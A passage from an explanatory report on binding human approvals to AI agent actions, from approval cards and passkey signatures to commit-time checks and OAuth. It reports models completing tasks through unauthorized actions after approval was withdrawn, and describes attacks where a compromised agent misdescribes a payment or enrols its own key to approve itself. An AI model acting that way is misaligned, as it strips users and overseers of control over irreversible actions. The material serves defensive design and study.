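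The marking rule is also too simple for some real requests. It marks an action as high-risk if, for example, the outside recipient or the amount doesn't appear in the user's instruction. The card wrongly blocked none of the legitimate scenarios, but those scenarios either had no outside recipient or had one that the user named. Ana wrote "my accountant" instead of an email address, so her ordinary email would get a warning and the script would refuse it. Irshad and colleagues acknowledge that recipients the user only implied can cause false warnings. A trusted copy of Ana's contacts could prevent this one.

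### What people do with the display

People are poor at noticing when their own agent gives them a false account. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) had 303 people work on realistic tasks, such as choosing a job candidate, with agents that the researchers had compromised. With only a general disclaimer at the start, participants noticed something wrong in 8.6% of cases. An alert that interrupted them when the output was suspicious raised this to 25.0%. Many participants were concentrating on finishing the task. They were not approving individual actions, but someone reading an approval card worded by the agent also needs to be able to doubt the agent.

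Cryptocurrency wallets offer a closer comparison, because their users approve structured transactions that they often can't interpret. *What I Sign Is Not What I See* (Qin and Duan, 2026) compared a standard wallet screen with one that explained each request in plain language. Among 128 experienced users, those who saw the explanations identified risky requests more accurately and found the work less demanding. The new screen also used colours to indicate risk, so the wording may not account for all of the improvement. In an earlier survey of 50 people, 78% reported checking the amount and 71% the recipient, but they rarely looked at details such as the expiry time. This is a good reason to put recipients in the title of Ana's card instead of in a list further down.

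People may not refuse an action even when they understand an accurate description of it. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) gave people without a software background a simulated day with an agent. Every action came with the same plain and correct description, including the data, recipient or amount. Seven of the 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 participants who decided on every action approved 96 of the 238 requests for these seven actions, or 40.3%. Thirty of them let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, 12 let it permanently delete an old timesheet, and seven let it announce publicly that the user was travelling.

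Some of these approvals may have been sensible, since a person can welcome a phone call they didn't request, and no real files or money were at stake. But a card that accurately describes an action doesn't show whether anyone asked for it. Putting the user's original words beside the action lets the person compare the two.

In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested this and more with 80 volunteers. In one scenario, a user allows an agent to send only summary totals to an outside auditor. The agent later asks to send the auditor `report.csv`. The recipient is correct and the file name looks ordinary, but the agent has filled the file with the raw invoice data that the user wanted to keep private. Ana's `receipt.pdf` could likewise contain her whole bank statement, and a card listing every argument of the email would not reveal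 it.

Twenty volunteers used each of four displays, and each person judged six bad requests and six harmless ones:

| What the display showed | Bad requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact arguments added | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The user's instructions and a full log added | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
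| The same facts, organized around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

The last display stated the combined effect in a sentence or two, for example that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. It may be better than the log, with an adjusted estimate of 7.9 percentage points fewer bad approvals, but with so few people the difference could also be chance (the 95% interval ran from 19.7 fewer to 3.8 more). For violations that depended on several earlier steps, there were seven bad approvals out of 30 with each display. Half of the requests were bad, so the volunteers had more reason to stay alert than Ana would after months of routine invoices.

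The participants became more accurate as these displays gave them more information, but a display can also raise people's confidence without improving their accuracy. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a redesigned view of an agent's work made people more confident, especially when they were wrong. One possible reason was a prominent column of green ticks, some of which marked requirements the agent had not met. A tick beside the account number on Ana's card would carry the same risk, unless trusted software had compared the number with one she already knew to be Meyer Paper's.

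## Signing an approval and proving it later

After Ana reads an accurate card and approves the payment, the system needs a record of her decision that her agent could not have produced. Other people may need to check that record if someone later disputes the payment. Several recent designs use a passkey for this.

### How a passkey signs an approval

A passkey is a pair of cryptographic keys that normally replaces a password. Ana's device holds the private key, and the website keeps the public key. W3C's standard *Web Authentication* (2026), or WebAuthn, describes how a sign-in works. The website sends a challenge, normally a random number, and the device prompts Ana for a fingerprint or PIN. The device then uses the private key to sign data that covers the challenge and the website's address. Anyone with the public key can check the signature but can't use that key to create another.

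Kodathala and colleagues turn this sign-in into an approval by computing the challenge from the action. In ASU, their gateway, the challenge for Ana's payment would be:

```
challenge = SHA-256(JCS({
  "tag":          "ASU-APPROVAL-v2",
  "digest":       D,
  "approval_id":  "...",
  "nonce":        "...",
  "grant_digest": null
}))
```

`D` is the digest of the action description. The approval identifier is unique to this request, and the nonce is a random value that the gateway uses only once, so two identical €480 payments need two signatures. The last field is empty unless Ana ticks "allow similar". If she does, it holds the digest of a standing grant, and her signature also covers the limits of that grant.

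Keeping the fields separate prevents one signature from being valid for two different sets of values. If the gateway joined the values end to end, identifier 12 with nonce 3 would give the same bytes as identifier 1 with nonce 23.

When the agent requests the payment, the gateway returns only an identifier for the pending approval. Ana's phone loads the card and the challenge directly from the gateway. After she approves, the gateway checks the signature against her public key. It also checks that the signature belongs to the right web address and that the phone verified her fingerprint or PIN, then stores the result as a receipt. Verification took a median of 3.4 milliseconds, so almost all the delay comes from the network and from Ana reading the card.

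SUDP, the protocol in which a custodian holds Ana's bank credential, uses a similar signature over a one-time value and the operation's digest. In Yu and colleagues' design, the same passkey tap also produces a secret that the custodian needs to decrypt the credential, so a thief who copied the custodian's database would get the encrypted credential but not the key.

### What a third party can check

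Suppose Ana's accountant questions the payment a year later. The accountant can recompute the digest from the action description, recompute the challenge from its fields, and check the signature with Ana's public key. The accountant can do all of this without the gateway, which may no longer exist.

Kodathala and colleagues audited ten agent systems and concluded that none produces a signed approval that an outsider could verify. The systems record approvals as unsigned flags in the saved state of a run.

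| Record of approval | What it identifies | Who could have produced it |
|---|---|---|
| A database flag set to "approved" | Whatever entry it belongs to | Anyone who can write to the database |
| A one-time code | No particular action | Anyone who has the code or the secret behind it |
| A code computed from the action with a shared key | The exact action | Ana's device or the service that checks the code |
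| A passkey signature | The exact action | Whoever can use the private key |

A code computed with a shared key may be enough for Ana and her bank while they trust each other. But it is weak evidence in court, because the bank could have computed the same code itself.

*Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions* (Schrock, 2026) proposes a standard format for authorization receipts and lists what they don't prove. Even with a valid passkey signature, a receipt made before the payment doesn't show that the payment went through, that Ana understood what she approved, or that her key is still valid today. Schrock treats a receipt as evidence, not authorization, so the bank still has to decide whether to accept it.

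The public key doesn't identify Ana either. Her organization needs a directory that matches keys to people, and whoever controls the directory could add their own key under her name. Schrock therefore wants the organization to sign the directory with its own key. If the company that runs the approval service maintains the directory, each new entry also needs a signature from an administrator at the organization or a group of existing approvers.

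Dates need separate evidence as well. Someone who steals Ana's private key in December can sign a payment and date it to March, and the signature will be valid. To rule this out, a verifier needs independent evidence that the signature existed in March, such as a timestamp from an outside service. If the required evidence is missing, under Schrock's rules the verifier must report the result as indeterminate instead of relying on the date in the receipt.

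### The device does not show what it signs

The challenge is an unreadable 32-byte string. The WebAuthn prompt on Ana's phone shows her account and the requesting website, but the payee and amount appear only on the web page. If the page shows one payment but sends the phone the challenge for another, the phone can't detect the mismatch.

To fill this gap, Rolf Lindemann, posting as rlin1, suggested in *Improved version of extension for Transaction Confirmation* that a phone or security key with a screen could show the transaction text and include it in the signed data. The signature would then be evidence that the device itself had displayed the text. The standard's maintainers closed the proposal. In June 2025 they also closed Lindemann's alternative, *Structured confirmation extension*, which replaced free text with defined kinds of transaction, such as moving money between two accounts.

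According to a participant in the *Transaction Confirmation* discussion, browser makers were reluctant to show free text in a sign-in prompt because users would have to understand that they were signing something as well as logging in. The participant said browser makers accept a separate standard for confirming payments because it displays a narrow set of financial details. The participant thought a free-text prompt was possible but would take significant design work.

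The question is not settled. Lindemann (2025) raised it again in *Re-Open "confirmation" discussion (see PR#2020)* at the request of the FIDO2 working group, which works on related standards for security keys. The standards blog self-issued (2026) also mentions a proposed extension for signing arbitrary data. This would let a device sign the payment details directly but would not by itself display them on its screen.

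For now, proving that a key signed an action doesn't prove that a person saw that action. The accountant can check the signature with the public key, but whether Ana saw the action depends on the page she was looking at and whether she read it.

### What the formal proof assumes

Kodathala and colleagues examined both claims with Tamarin, a program that analyses security protocols. Given a protocol's rules and a property that should hold, Tamarin tries to prove that no sequence of messages can break the property, or to find one that does. In this model, the agent chooses every tool call, sees every reply and signature, and can send the gateway any message, but it cannot break the cryptography. The results cover any number of sessions.

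The researchers wrote 53 statements about ASU and several weaker or altered designs, and Tamarin gave the expected verdict on all of them. The researchers expected some statements to fail, so not all 53 verdicts are proofs of security. For example, Tamarin found attacks on one-time codes relayed through the agent's chat and on a typed "yes". These failures are useful because a model in which every design looked secure would probably be missing the attacks.

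For ASU, Tamarin proved that a payment runs under an approval only if Ana approved that payment beforehand. It also proved that someone who has only her public key will accept a receipt only if her device signed exactly that action and approval identifier. The guarantee about Ana's own decision rests on three assumptions:

- Ana decides from the trusted fields on the card, not from the agent's explanation.
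- The agent cannot enrol a passkey in her name.
- The page that shows the card is honest, so the phone receives the challenge that belongs to that card.

The researchers then removed each assumption in turn and left everything else unchanged. Tamarin found an attack each time:

| Assumption removed | Attack | Guarantee that fails | Guarantee that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana decides from the trusted fields | The agent's explanation describes a payment of 5 to Alice, but the action pays 500 to an attacker | Ana approved the payment that ran | Her key signed the payment that ran |
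| The agent cannot enrol a key | The agent enrols the first key in Ana's name and approves its own requests | Ana approved the payment, and her device signed it | Each approval works only once |
| The page is honest | The page shows one card and has the phone sign the challenge for another | Ana approved the payment that ran, and a valid receipt proves it | Her key signed the action in the receipt |

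A failure at enrolment does the most damage, because every later signature in Ana's name may then be the agent's. ASU requires a one-time token before it accepts a person's first passkey. Someone has to deliver that token to Ana through a channel the agent cannot reach, which is manageable because it happens only once.

It is harder to guarantee that the page accurately shows what Ana is approving. ASU serves the page from the gateway and rejects the agent's credentials there, so a compromised agent can't change it. Someone who controlled the gateway could still show Ana the wrong card. Schrock considers this kind of mismatch "the gravest risk in this protocol" and recommends a second display for high-value actions, with text from a source other than the company running the approval service. For instance, Ana's bank could separately send the payee and amount to her phone for her to compare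 with the card.

Schrock's format can also include a digest of the card's text in the data that Ana signs. A verifier can then check whether the text matched the action. But Ana might not have seen that text, because malicious software could have altered the display after the signing program prepared the text.

The proof covers a model of ASU's protocol, not the roughly 5,600 lines of code in the gateway. The model assumes that different actions always produce different cards, and it leaves out any free text that a standing grant lets the agent vary. Tamarin cannot establish whether people base their decisions on the trusted fields, which would require experiments with people.

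### A second device made no measurable difference

Using a phone takes more effort than answering a prompt on the agent's computer. Kodathala and colleagues tested whether the extra effort is worthwhile by comparing ASU with a design that shows the same trusted card on the agent's computer, without a phone or a signature. The two designs gave the same result in 137 of 140 combinations of attack scenario and simulated approver.

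In the other three combinations, an agent tried to use a standing grant for emails to reach a new recipient. The phone and computer results differed because only the phone version offered "allow similar". For a simulated approver that sometimes overlooked a changed recipient, the option reduced the attack's success rate from 20% to zero, because the grant didn't cover the new address. For one that often approved without reading, it raised the rate from 30% to 70%, because one careless approval also covered later emails.

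As in the AgentDojo tests, the simulated attacker never controlled the computer's display, so the experiment could not have shown the phone's main advantage. Malicious software that controlled Ana's laptop could even press "approve" itself. Giving the simulated attacker this power would have made the result just as predictable, but in the phone's favor, since a prompt offers no protection from someone who controls it. It would be more informative to know how often attackers gain such control in practice, and whether people read more carefully on a separate device.

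Kodathala and colleagues conclude that a second device is worthwhile if the agent's computer may be compromised or if someone will need to prove the approval later. How well it protects against a compromised computer depends on where the passkey is. W3C allows both device-bound passkeys, which stay on one device, and synced passkeys, which a person can use on several. If Ana's passkey syncs to the laptop where her agent runs, software that takes over the laptop may be able to use the passkey there, and a valid signature no longer shows that her phone was involved. Schrock recommends device-bound keys for approvals.

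### Five requirements for approval evidence

Ana's bank, the company that operates her agent and her accountant may each keep a record of the payment. Many proposed formats for these records have a place for human approval but don't define what goes in it. *Binding Named-Human Authorization Evidence into Agent-Action Records* (Schrock, 2026) identifies eleven such formats and proposes one definition for all of them. A record can contain the signed approval or only its digest. Using only the digest keeps Ana's name out of the record until someone with a reason to see the approval asks for it.

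This is an individual proposal, not an IETF standard. Schrock, of the company EMILIA Protocol, published the first version as an Internet-Draft on 3 July 2026, and it expires on 4 January 2027. The IETF's page for the draft listed no working group. The draft uses EMILIA's own receipts as its main example and doesn't claim support from the designers of the other formats.

It sets five requirements:

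1. A verifier must be able to check the approval itself, by comparing its digest or verifying its signature. A field that merely states that a human approved is not evidence.
2. The approval and the record must refer to the same action. Ana's approval of €480 has no value in a record of a €4,800 payment, even though her signature is genuine.
3. A verifier must report separately whether the evidence is valid and whether it accepts the source.
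4. If a policy requires human approval, a record with no approval, or with one that nobody can retrieve, is insufficient.
5. If a record contains both the approval and its digest, they must match. Otherwise neither counts.

The third requirement deals with evidence that is mathematically sound but comes from the wrong person. A stranger could create a pair of keys, label them "Ana" and sign a payment to himself. The digest would match and the signature would be valid, but the bank must still reject the evidence because it never received that public key from a source it trusts. If the verification software reported only "valid", an employee could easily mistake the stranger's signature for Ana's.

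Schrock also distinguishes a refusal from missing evidence. If Ana declines the payment, her device can sign the refusal, which gives the accountant positive evidence of her decision. A recorded revocation or expiry is also positive evidence. If the accountant finds no record at all, Ana may have refused, but it may also be that nobody asked her or that someone lost the file.

If a verifier searches for an approval and finds none, it can add that result to the evidence by signing a statement that records the result, the sources it searched and when it searched them. This proves only that those sources contained no approval at that time, because one might still exist elsewhere.

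In the draft on receipts, Schrock allows a stronger conclusion when a policy required a signed approval before an action. In that case, the absence of any valid receipt is evidence that something bypassed the control. To conclude this about Ana's payment, the accountant would have to establish that no valid receipt exists, not just that nobody has produced one.

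## Running only what was approved

After Ana approves the payment to Meyer Paper, software still has to send it to the bank. Before then, the agent may supply different arguments or repeat its request, and afterwards the bank's reply may get lost. The enforcement point has to ensure that one approval leads to at most one payment, and that any payment made is the one Ana approved.

### From approval to execution

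In ASU, the gateway that Kodathala and colleagues built, the agent's first request doesn't run anything. ASU stores the action description and gives the agent an identifier. After Ana approves on her phone, the agent calls again with the identifier, and the gateway does roughly this:

```
approval = find(identifier)
if now >= approval.expires_at:        refuse
if approval.approver is not Ana:      refuse
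if not change_status(approval, from="approved", to="used"):
                                      refuse
send_to_bank(approval.stored_action)
```

The last line takes the payment from the gateway's storage. If the agent sends arguments with its second call, ASU compares their digest with the stored one and refuses the request if the two digests differ. If they match, ASU still runs the stored copy.

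The gateway must check that the status is "approved" and change it to "used" in one indivisible step. Suppose a network fault delivers the agent's second call twice. If the gateway read and updated the status in separate operations, it could read "approved" for both calls before writing "used" for either, and Meyer Paper would receive €960. Databases avoid this with an operation that changes a value only if it still matches the expected value, so one call succeeds and the other fails.

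*Agenra* (2026), a language for writing agent permissions, also specifies that the system uses up a permission before the tool runs. If the gateway crashes between the two steps, Ana's approval is gone and the payment may not have been sent, which is inconvenient. In the opposite order, a crash could leave the approval valid after the invoice has been paid.

The agent doesn't have to wait while Ana decides. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes a system that saves the complete call as a snapshot, lets the agent continue with other tasks, and resumes from the snapshot when the approval arrives. Ana might answer hours later, so the approval needs an expiry time. Sample code in UT Austin's slides allows 15 minutes.

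Kodathala and colleagues tested three failures that can occur after approval: the arguments change, the approval is used twice, or a file link is changed to point somewhere else. All three occurred in every trial when the approval covered a whole run or session, and none occurred with ASU. This is unsurprising, since a program that runs only its stored copy cannot run any other. The protection also adds little delay. On a laptop, ASU took a median of 3.5 milliseconds to answer a call that needed approval and 36 microseconds to evaluate its policy, excluding network delays and the time Ana spends deciding.

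### What "fail closed" means

A system fails closed if it blocks any action it cannot confirm is allowed. AegisAgent's *ADR-0005* (2026), a design record from an open-source project, lists situations that call for failing closed, including an unknown tool, an unreachable gateway, an expired approval and a digest that doesn't match.

The developers of TYPO3, a content management system, found that when their function for recording approvals hit an error, it logged a warning and let the run continue. A destructive call could therefore run with no record of who had approved it. TYPO3's *ADR-132* (2026) requires the action to stop if the approval cannot be recorded.

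Failing closed, or blocking any action whose approval can't be confirmed, also blocks some approved actions. If the approval database is down on the day Ana's invoice is due, her agent can't pay it. That is tolerable because she can still pay through the bank's website. For an agent that shuts down overheating equipment, blocking every uncertain action could be more dangerous than allowing it.

### Microsoft's ADR 0030

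Microsoft (2026) announced its Agent Governance Toolkit in April 2026. The project documents its design choices in architecture decision records (ADRs), and ADR 0030 specifies an approval protocol much like ASU's. According to Microsoft's *Architecture Decision Records*, "accepted" means the project has implemented a decision. Kodathala and colleagues say ADR 0030 was accepted on 11 June 2026, while Santos-Grueiro gives 13 September.

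The protocol computes a digest of the whole action, uses up the approval when the action executes, and blocks the action if validation fails. It also keeps a log in which each entry includes a digest of the previous one, so later edits are detectable. When Kodathala and colleagues tested the implementation, it rejected changed arguments and accepted each approval only once. They considered it the strongest outside design they tested.

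Under ADR 0030, a language model may advise, but its output doesn't count as human approval and cannot complete a stage that requires a person. This rule applies even though models refused 98% of bad requests when shown a trusted card, because a model reads text that an attacker may have written, and recording its answer as human consent would make the record false. AWS similarly advises that fixed rules should decide how risk is classified, though a model exposed to the same untrusted content as the request may contribute an opinion.

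The protocol leaves the organization that runs it to provide the trusted display and keep the approval channel out of the agent's reach. ADR 0030 also doesn't require the approver's own signature over the action, so its log is weaker evidence for an outsider than a passkey signature.

Weng's *What You Approve Is What Executes* starts from the description of the action. It requires the action a coding agent executes to match the one the person saw, and it specifies what the screen must disclose. According to Kodathala and colleagues, it assumes a trusted path to the person instead of building one. In Santos-Grueiro's comparison, both Weng's design and ADR 0030 tie approval to the exact action, but only ADR 0030 requires the approval to be current when the action executes. For Ana, Weng's matching requirement would matter most if the agent tried to pay through a script, and ADR 0030's single-use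 rule if it sent an ordinary payment twice.

### What ten agent runtimes do

A runtime is the software that runs an agent's steps and pauses it for approval. Kodathala and colleagues audited ten of them. They ran tests on nine, using a stand-in for the language model so that its choices couldn't affect the results, and examined the tenth from its released code. They could measure whether approval was tied to the action in eight approval mechanisms:

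| Result | Mechanisms | Could the action change after approval? |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | 3 | No, in these tests |
| Partly passed | 1 | Yes, by someone able to write to the saved data |
| Failed | 4 | Yes, through the runtime's ordinary functions |

The four runtimes that failed lacked stored execution. When a run resumed, they used whatever arguments were present then, even if those differed from what the person had seen. In one runtime, the fault was already publicly known to affect a range of versions, and the researchers also found it in two later releases.

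Limits meant to make approvals single-use were often incomplete. Five mechanisms recorded an approval's use only in the run's saved state. If somebody restored an earlier copy of that state, the same approval worked again, because it had no expiry or one-time value of its own. The audit also found that none of the ten produces an approval record outsiders can verify, but this finding comes from reading the software's interfaces, not from experiments.

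These results apply to what developers get by default. A careful team can store approvals separately and allow only a trusted service to resume a run. The audit also didn't test proprietary coding agents such as Claude Code and Cursor, so it doesn't show how they compare.

### When the action stays the same but the facts change

Suppose Ana approves the payment at ten and the gateway is due to send it at three. At noon, Meyer Paper reports that it has changed banks. The digest still matches and the approval hasn't expired, so the gateway sends €480 to the old account, as Ana approved.

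The remedy is to record the facts the approval depends on and check them again at the end. Here, the description could include the version number of Meyer Paper's entry in Ana's supplier list. If the version number has changed, the gateway should stop rather than insert the new account number, because Ana hasn't approved a payment to that account and the notice about the new bank may be fraudulent. UT Austin's slides likewise advise stopping and preparing a new request instead of extending the old approval.

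Santos-Grueiro calls the general rule commit-time authorization. The commit is the moment when an effect becomes durable, and the service must have a complete and current justification for the effect at that moment. For Ana's payment, the justification might consist of these parts:

| Part | What must be true when the bank commits |
|---|---|
| Grant | Ana's approval is still in force |
| Premises | The supplier entry and invoice are unchanged |
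| Dependencies | Any required second approver has agreed |
| Binding | The request has the approved payee, account and amount |
| Eligibility | Nobody has cancelled the task that the payment belongs to |

All the parts must belong to the same justification. Suppose Ana approves the payment when the invoice record is at version 7. Meyer Paper then adds a note about a possible refund, which creates version 8. Ana's business partner approves the same payment at version 8 but later withdraws his approval. A check that tested each condition separately would let the payment through, because Ana's approval is still in force and her partner's was for the current version. But Ana approved the payment before the refund note was added, and her partner no longer approves it. Santos-Grueiro proved in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, that requiring one complete justification prevents this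 mixing if the services that issue the evidence are honest and give each justification a unique identifier.

### Why the last check must be part of the write

Checking just before execution leaves a gap, because Ana may withdraw her approval after the check and before the payment. Santos-Grueiro tested this with one service that held approvals and another that held support tickets. Across 300 runs, the agents submitted updates to the ticket service under different kinds of check. Every design let valid updates through, but they handled withdrawn approvals differently:

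| Check | Approval withdrawn before the check | Approval withdrawn just after it |
|---|---|---|
| None | Applied | Applied |
| Ticket version only | Applied | Applied |
| Approval and ticket, then a separate write | Refused | Applied |
| Reservation that the write uses up | Refused | Refused |

The ticket version was no help because the ticket hadn't changed. Reading both services caught earlier withdrawals but not later ones.

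The reservation in the last row connects two services that cannot update their data in one step. In Ana's case, the approval service would issue a reservation, which is a short-lived permission for this exact payment, and the bank would use it up as it paid. If Ana withdrew her approval before the service issued the reservation, the service would refuse to issue it. If she withdrew her approval afterwards, the bank could still use the reservation until it expired.

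A shorter reservation reduces this risk but may expire before an honest payment finishes. In tests with 16 simultaneous updates to different tickets, at least 95% finished within a 100-millisecond reservation when each client ran as a separate process. When all 16 updates were to the same ticket, only one could succeed, because it changed the version number that the other 15 depended on.

The check by CommitGate, Santos-Grueiro's program for selecting a justification, added less than a millisecond on average to a complete path of about 50 milliseconds. Choosing the premises is harder. In another test, a policy tied each approval to the version of the whole ticket, so a change to a field the agent hadn't read blocked otherwise acceptable updates. Ana's gateway would have the same problem if it refused to pay Meyer Paper because somebody had corrected the supplier's phone number.

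### Language models do not reliably notice the change

An agent could in principle check for itself. Santos-Grueiro gave five models 18 tasks in which a person or service withdrew an approval or changed some other necessary fact partway through. The instructions said to make a change only while the approval and its conditions still held. Each model faced 36 such changes with no signal, 36 with a notice and 36 with a tool for looking up the current status. The table shows how many tasks it completed through an unauthorized action:

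| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

Fable's totals are smaller because its provider refused some requests. The three stronger models nearly always stopped when told about the change, but only GPT-5.6 Sol used the status tool consistently. In some of the cases where the model wasn't told, it could not have found out, so those results reflect missing information more than poor judgement.

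Better models wouldn't close the gap entirely. LangChain, a widely used framework for building agents, has a component that pauses a tool call for human approval. Santos-Grueiro changed the relevant facts during the pause in 23 runs, and LangChain carried out all 28 pending writes without authority. The model had no turn between the change and the execution, so it had no chance to stop the writes. A check that Santos-Grueiro added just before the tool ran blocked all 28 writes in the matching tests.

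Ordinary measures of success can miss actions taken without approval. In three customer-service tasks from the benchmark τ-bench, four of the five models made every requested change after the customer's approval had been withdrawn. The benchmark gave them full marks because it scored only the final database.

An agent can sometimes continue a task after one of its actions is refused. In coding tests, a release service withdrew permission to publish to the live system but still allowed publishing to a test system. After a refusal, the three stronger models published to the test system in 11 of 12 runs, as their instructions allowed. Ana could give her agent a similar fallback, such as saving the payment as a draft.

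Other designs use the same rule. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) ties an approval to the current state and uses it up before the first irreversible stage. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes several more systems that check for fresh evidence or current authority before an action takes effect.

### When the reply gets lost

Suppose the bank pays Meyer Paper, but its confirmation never reaches the gateway. Meyer Paper may be paid twice if the gateway tries again, or if it reports a failure and Ana approves a replacement payment. Failing closed cannot stop a request that the gateway has already sent.

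*Cross-Interface Authorization for AI Computer-Use Agents* (2026) distinguishes a refusal from an unknown result. If the service may have acted but the receipt is missing, the result is unknown. The caller must then look up the original operation and not submit an equivalent new one, even if the agent switches from a bank's programming interface to its website.

Payment services help prevent duplicate payments with an idempotency key, a unique label that the caller attaches to a request. If the service receives the same label and the same request again, it returns the first result instead of paying again. But the key doesn't show that the first request was the approved one, and the service treats a replacement request with a new key as a new payment.

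*AID-Guard* (Tong, Dai and Guo, 2026) combines the key with a check at commit, which compares the exact request and the provider's current state with what the user approved. Each approval can be used only once, and if the reply is lost, it stays reserved for the first request. AID-Guard frees the approval, or transfers it to one replacement request, only after it has evidence that the first request had no effect and the provider has blocked that request from taking effect later. Cancelling a retry at the gateway isn't enough, because the original request may still be in transit.

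The researchers tried this with the test version of Stripe, a payment company. All 210 trials of ordinary payments, repeats, conflicts and similar cases ended as the researchers had predicted. In 30 further trials, Stripe cancelled the first payment, rejected a later attempt to confirm it, and completed one replacement. In another 30, a confirmation and a cancellation overlapped, and Stripe cancelled the payment every time. Ten tests with a crash after cancellation also produced no duplicate. Tests with the email service Resend gave the same result for ten scheduled emails, but Resend keeps idempotency keys for only 24 hours, which limits how long the protection lasts.

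AID-Guard also caught problems that arose after other defences had accepted an action. Tong and colleagues took accepted actions from four setups, three of which had defences against prompt injection, and then introduced 20 faults, such as a changed request or an outdated fact. Without AID-Guard, 12 faults led to unauthorized effects and four to duplicates, while the provider rejected the other four. With it, none of the 20 got through, and all eight valid actions still worked.

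The prototype is slow. A successful action took a median of 6.8 seconds, compared with 2.9 seconds without AID-Guard, and recovery from a lost reply averaged 10 seconds. Ana would hardly notice four more seconds on an invoice, but the delays would add up for an agent making hundreds of small changes. Tong and colleagues attribute most of the delay to repeated checks and to saving each step, which they hadn't optimized.

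Strict approval in advance also prevented useful work. When users approved an exact list of calls before the agent began, DeepSeek V4 Flash completed 20 of 48 harmless tasks, compared with 41 without protection. Qwen3 Max fell from 42 to 25. Most of DeepSeek's additional failures occurred when it called a listed tool with slightly different arguments. Ana would avoid much of this by approving each payment after the agent has prepared it, but would be interrupted during the task.

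### What nobody can recheck or take back

A gateway can recheck only facts that some system records. If Meyer Paper has changed banks but hasn't told anyone, Ana's supplier list is still at the same version and the payment passes. The check also doesn't protect her if the policy leaves out a relevant fact or the agent can reach the bank by another route.

AID-Guard also depends on the provider, whose service must be able to make an action conditional on the current version of a record. For recovery, AID-Guard needs a reliable way to look up results and block old requests. If a bank offers neither a lookup nor protection against repeated requests, AID-Guard leaves an unanswered payment marked as uncertain and does not allow a retry, so someone has to settle the matter with the bank.

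Once the gateway has submitted a payment, withdrawing the approval prevents later actions but may not stop that one. A refund is a second transaction that depends on Meyer Paper or the bank, and it doesn't erase the first. An email to the wrong person is worse, because no later message can make the recipient forget it.

Some of this risk can be addressed before the commit. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a system for coding agents that runs a command, reports its effects to a language model acting as approver, and keeps the resulting state only if the model approves. This gives the approver much better information than the command's text. The method suits file changes made in an isolated copy, but it works for bank transfers only if the bank provides such a copy.

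A delay gives people time to notice a mistake. The Resend tests could cancel emails because the service had scheduled but not yet sent them. Ana's bank could hold a payment to a new account until the next morning. But the supplier's details might change overnight, so the bank would need to repeat its checks before releasing the money.

A reversible step lets an agent prepare an action without committing to it. *Constraining the Commit Boundary* (2026) describes a system that can place a proposed change to a database of linked records in an isolated copy. Permission to do that doesn't include permission to publish the change, which requires a new decision. Ana's agent could likewise save the email to her accountant as a draft or move old files to a recycle bin. If the recycle bin empties itself after 30 days, however, somebody must also have approved the permanent deletion.

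## Asking for approval through OAuth and related protocols

A gateway like ASU belongs to whoever set up Ana's agent, and her bank may know nothing about it. If the bank wants evidence that Ana approved a transfer before it moves her money, the agent, the bank and Ana's phone need a common set of messages for requesting her approval and reporting her answer. OAuth and its extensions provide most of these messages, and several groups worked on the rest during 2026.

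### One payment as a scope and as structured details

With ordinary OAuth, the agent requests access for Ana's payment with a scope such as:

```
scope=make_payments
```

Rich Authorization Requests (RAR), the extension by Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell also known as RFC 9396, adds a parameter called `authorization_details`. It holds a list of JSON objects, and one of them could describe the payment:

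```
authorization_details=[{
  "type": "payment",
  "actions": ["initiate"],
  "instructedAmount": {"currency": "EUR", "amount": "480.00"},
  "creditorName": "Meyer Paper",
  "creditorAccount": {"iban": "DE89370400440532013000"}
}]
```

Every object must have a `type`, which determines the other fields it may contain. The authorization server must reject any object that has an unknown type or breaks its type's rules. The server can show Ana the amount and the account before she decides. If she agrees, it issues an access token tied to those details. The bank's payment service then reads the details from the token or requests them from the authorization server.

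All this work is wasted if the payment service ignores the details. A service written for scopes might check only that the token is genuine and current, and it would then accept Ana's €480 token with a request to pay €4,800. Rosomakho, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *OAuth Transaction Authorization Challenge*, a draft for approving single transactions, require the service to compare the details with the operation the agent requests. For Ana's payment, the bank would need at least these checks:

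| What the bank checks | What could happen without the check |
|---|---|
| Who issued the token | The agent could present a token from a server the bank doesn't trust |
| Which service the token is for | A token for Ana's accounting software could work at the bank |
| The expiry time | The agent could use an approval from last month |
| The amount and currency | The bank could pay €4,800 |
| The payee's account | The money could go to a stranger |
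| Whether the agent has already used the token | Meyer Paper could receive €480 twice |

A bank that uses OAuth should already check a token's issuer, intended service and expiry time. Its programmers would need to add code to compare the amount and account and to keep a list of used tokens.

They also have to choose the fields well. The sample £5,000 payment in the draft by Rosomakho and colleagues includes the payee's name but not their account number. If a bank copied that example and took the account number from the agent's request, Ana's approval would cover any account the agent labelled "Meyer Paper".

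### Asking Ana on her phone

OAuth normally gets consent by sending the user's browser to the authorization server, which is awkward when the agent is working alone and Ana is on a train. Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA), an OpenID Foundation standard, lets the agent's software contact the authorization server directly. The server then contacts Ana on a device it already associates with her.

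The exchange begins with a request from the agent:

```
POST /backchannel-authentication

scope=openid
login_hint=ana@example.com
binding_message=K7-42
authorization_details=[{"type": "payment", ...}]
```

The login hint identifies the person to ask. CIBA on its own uses scopes, but RFC 9396 allows a CIBA request to carry authorization details as well, so this one can include the full description of the payment. The agent also proves its own identity to the server, and the server replies:

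```
{"auth_req_id": "req-5129", "expires_in": 300, "interval": 5}
```

This reply means only that the server has accepted the request. The agent now has an identifier for the request and five minutes to get an answer, and it must wait at least five seconds between checks.

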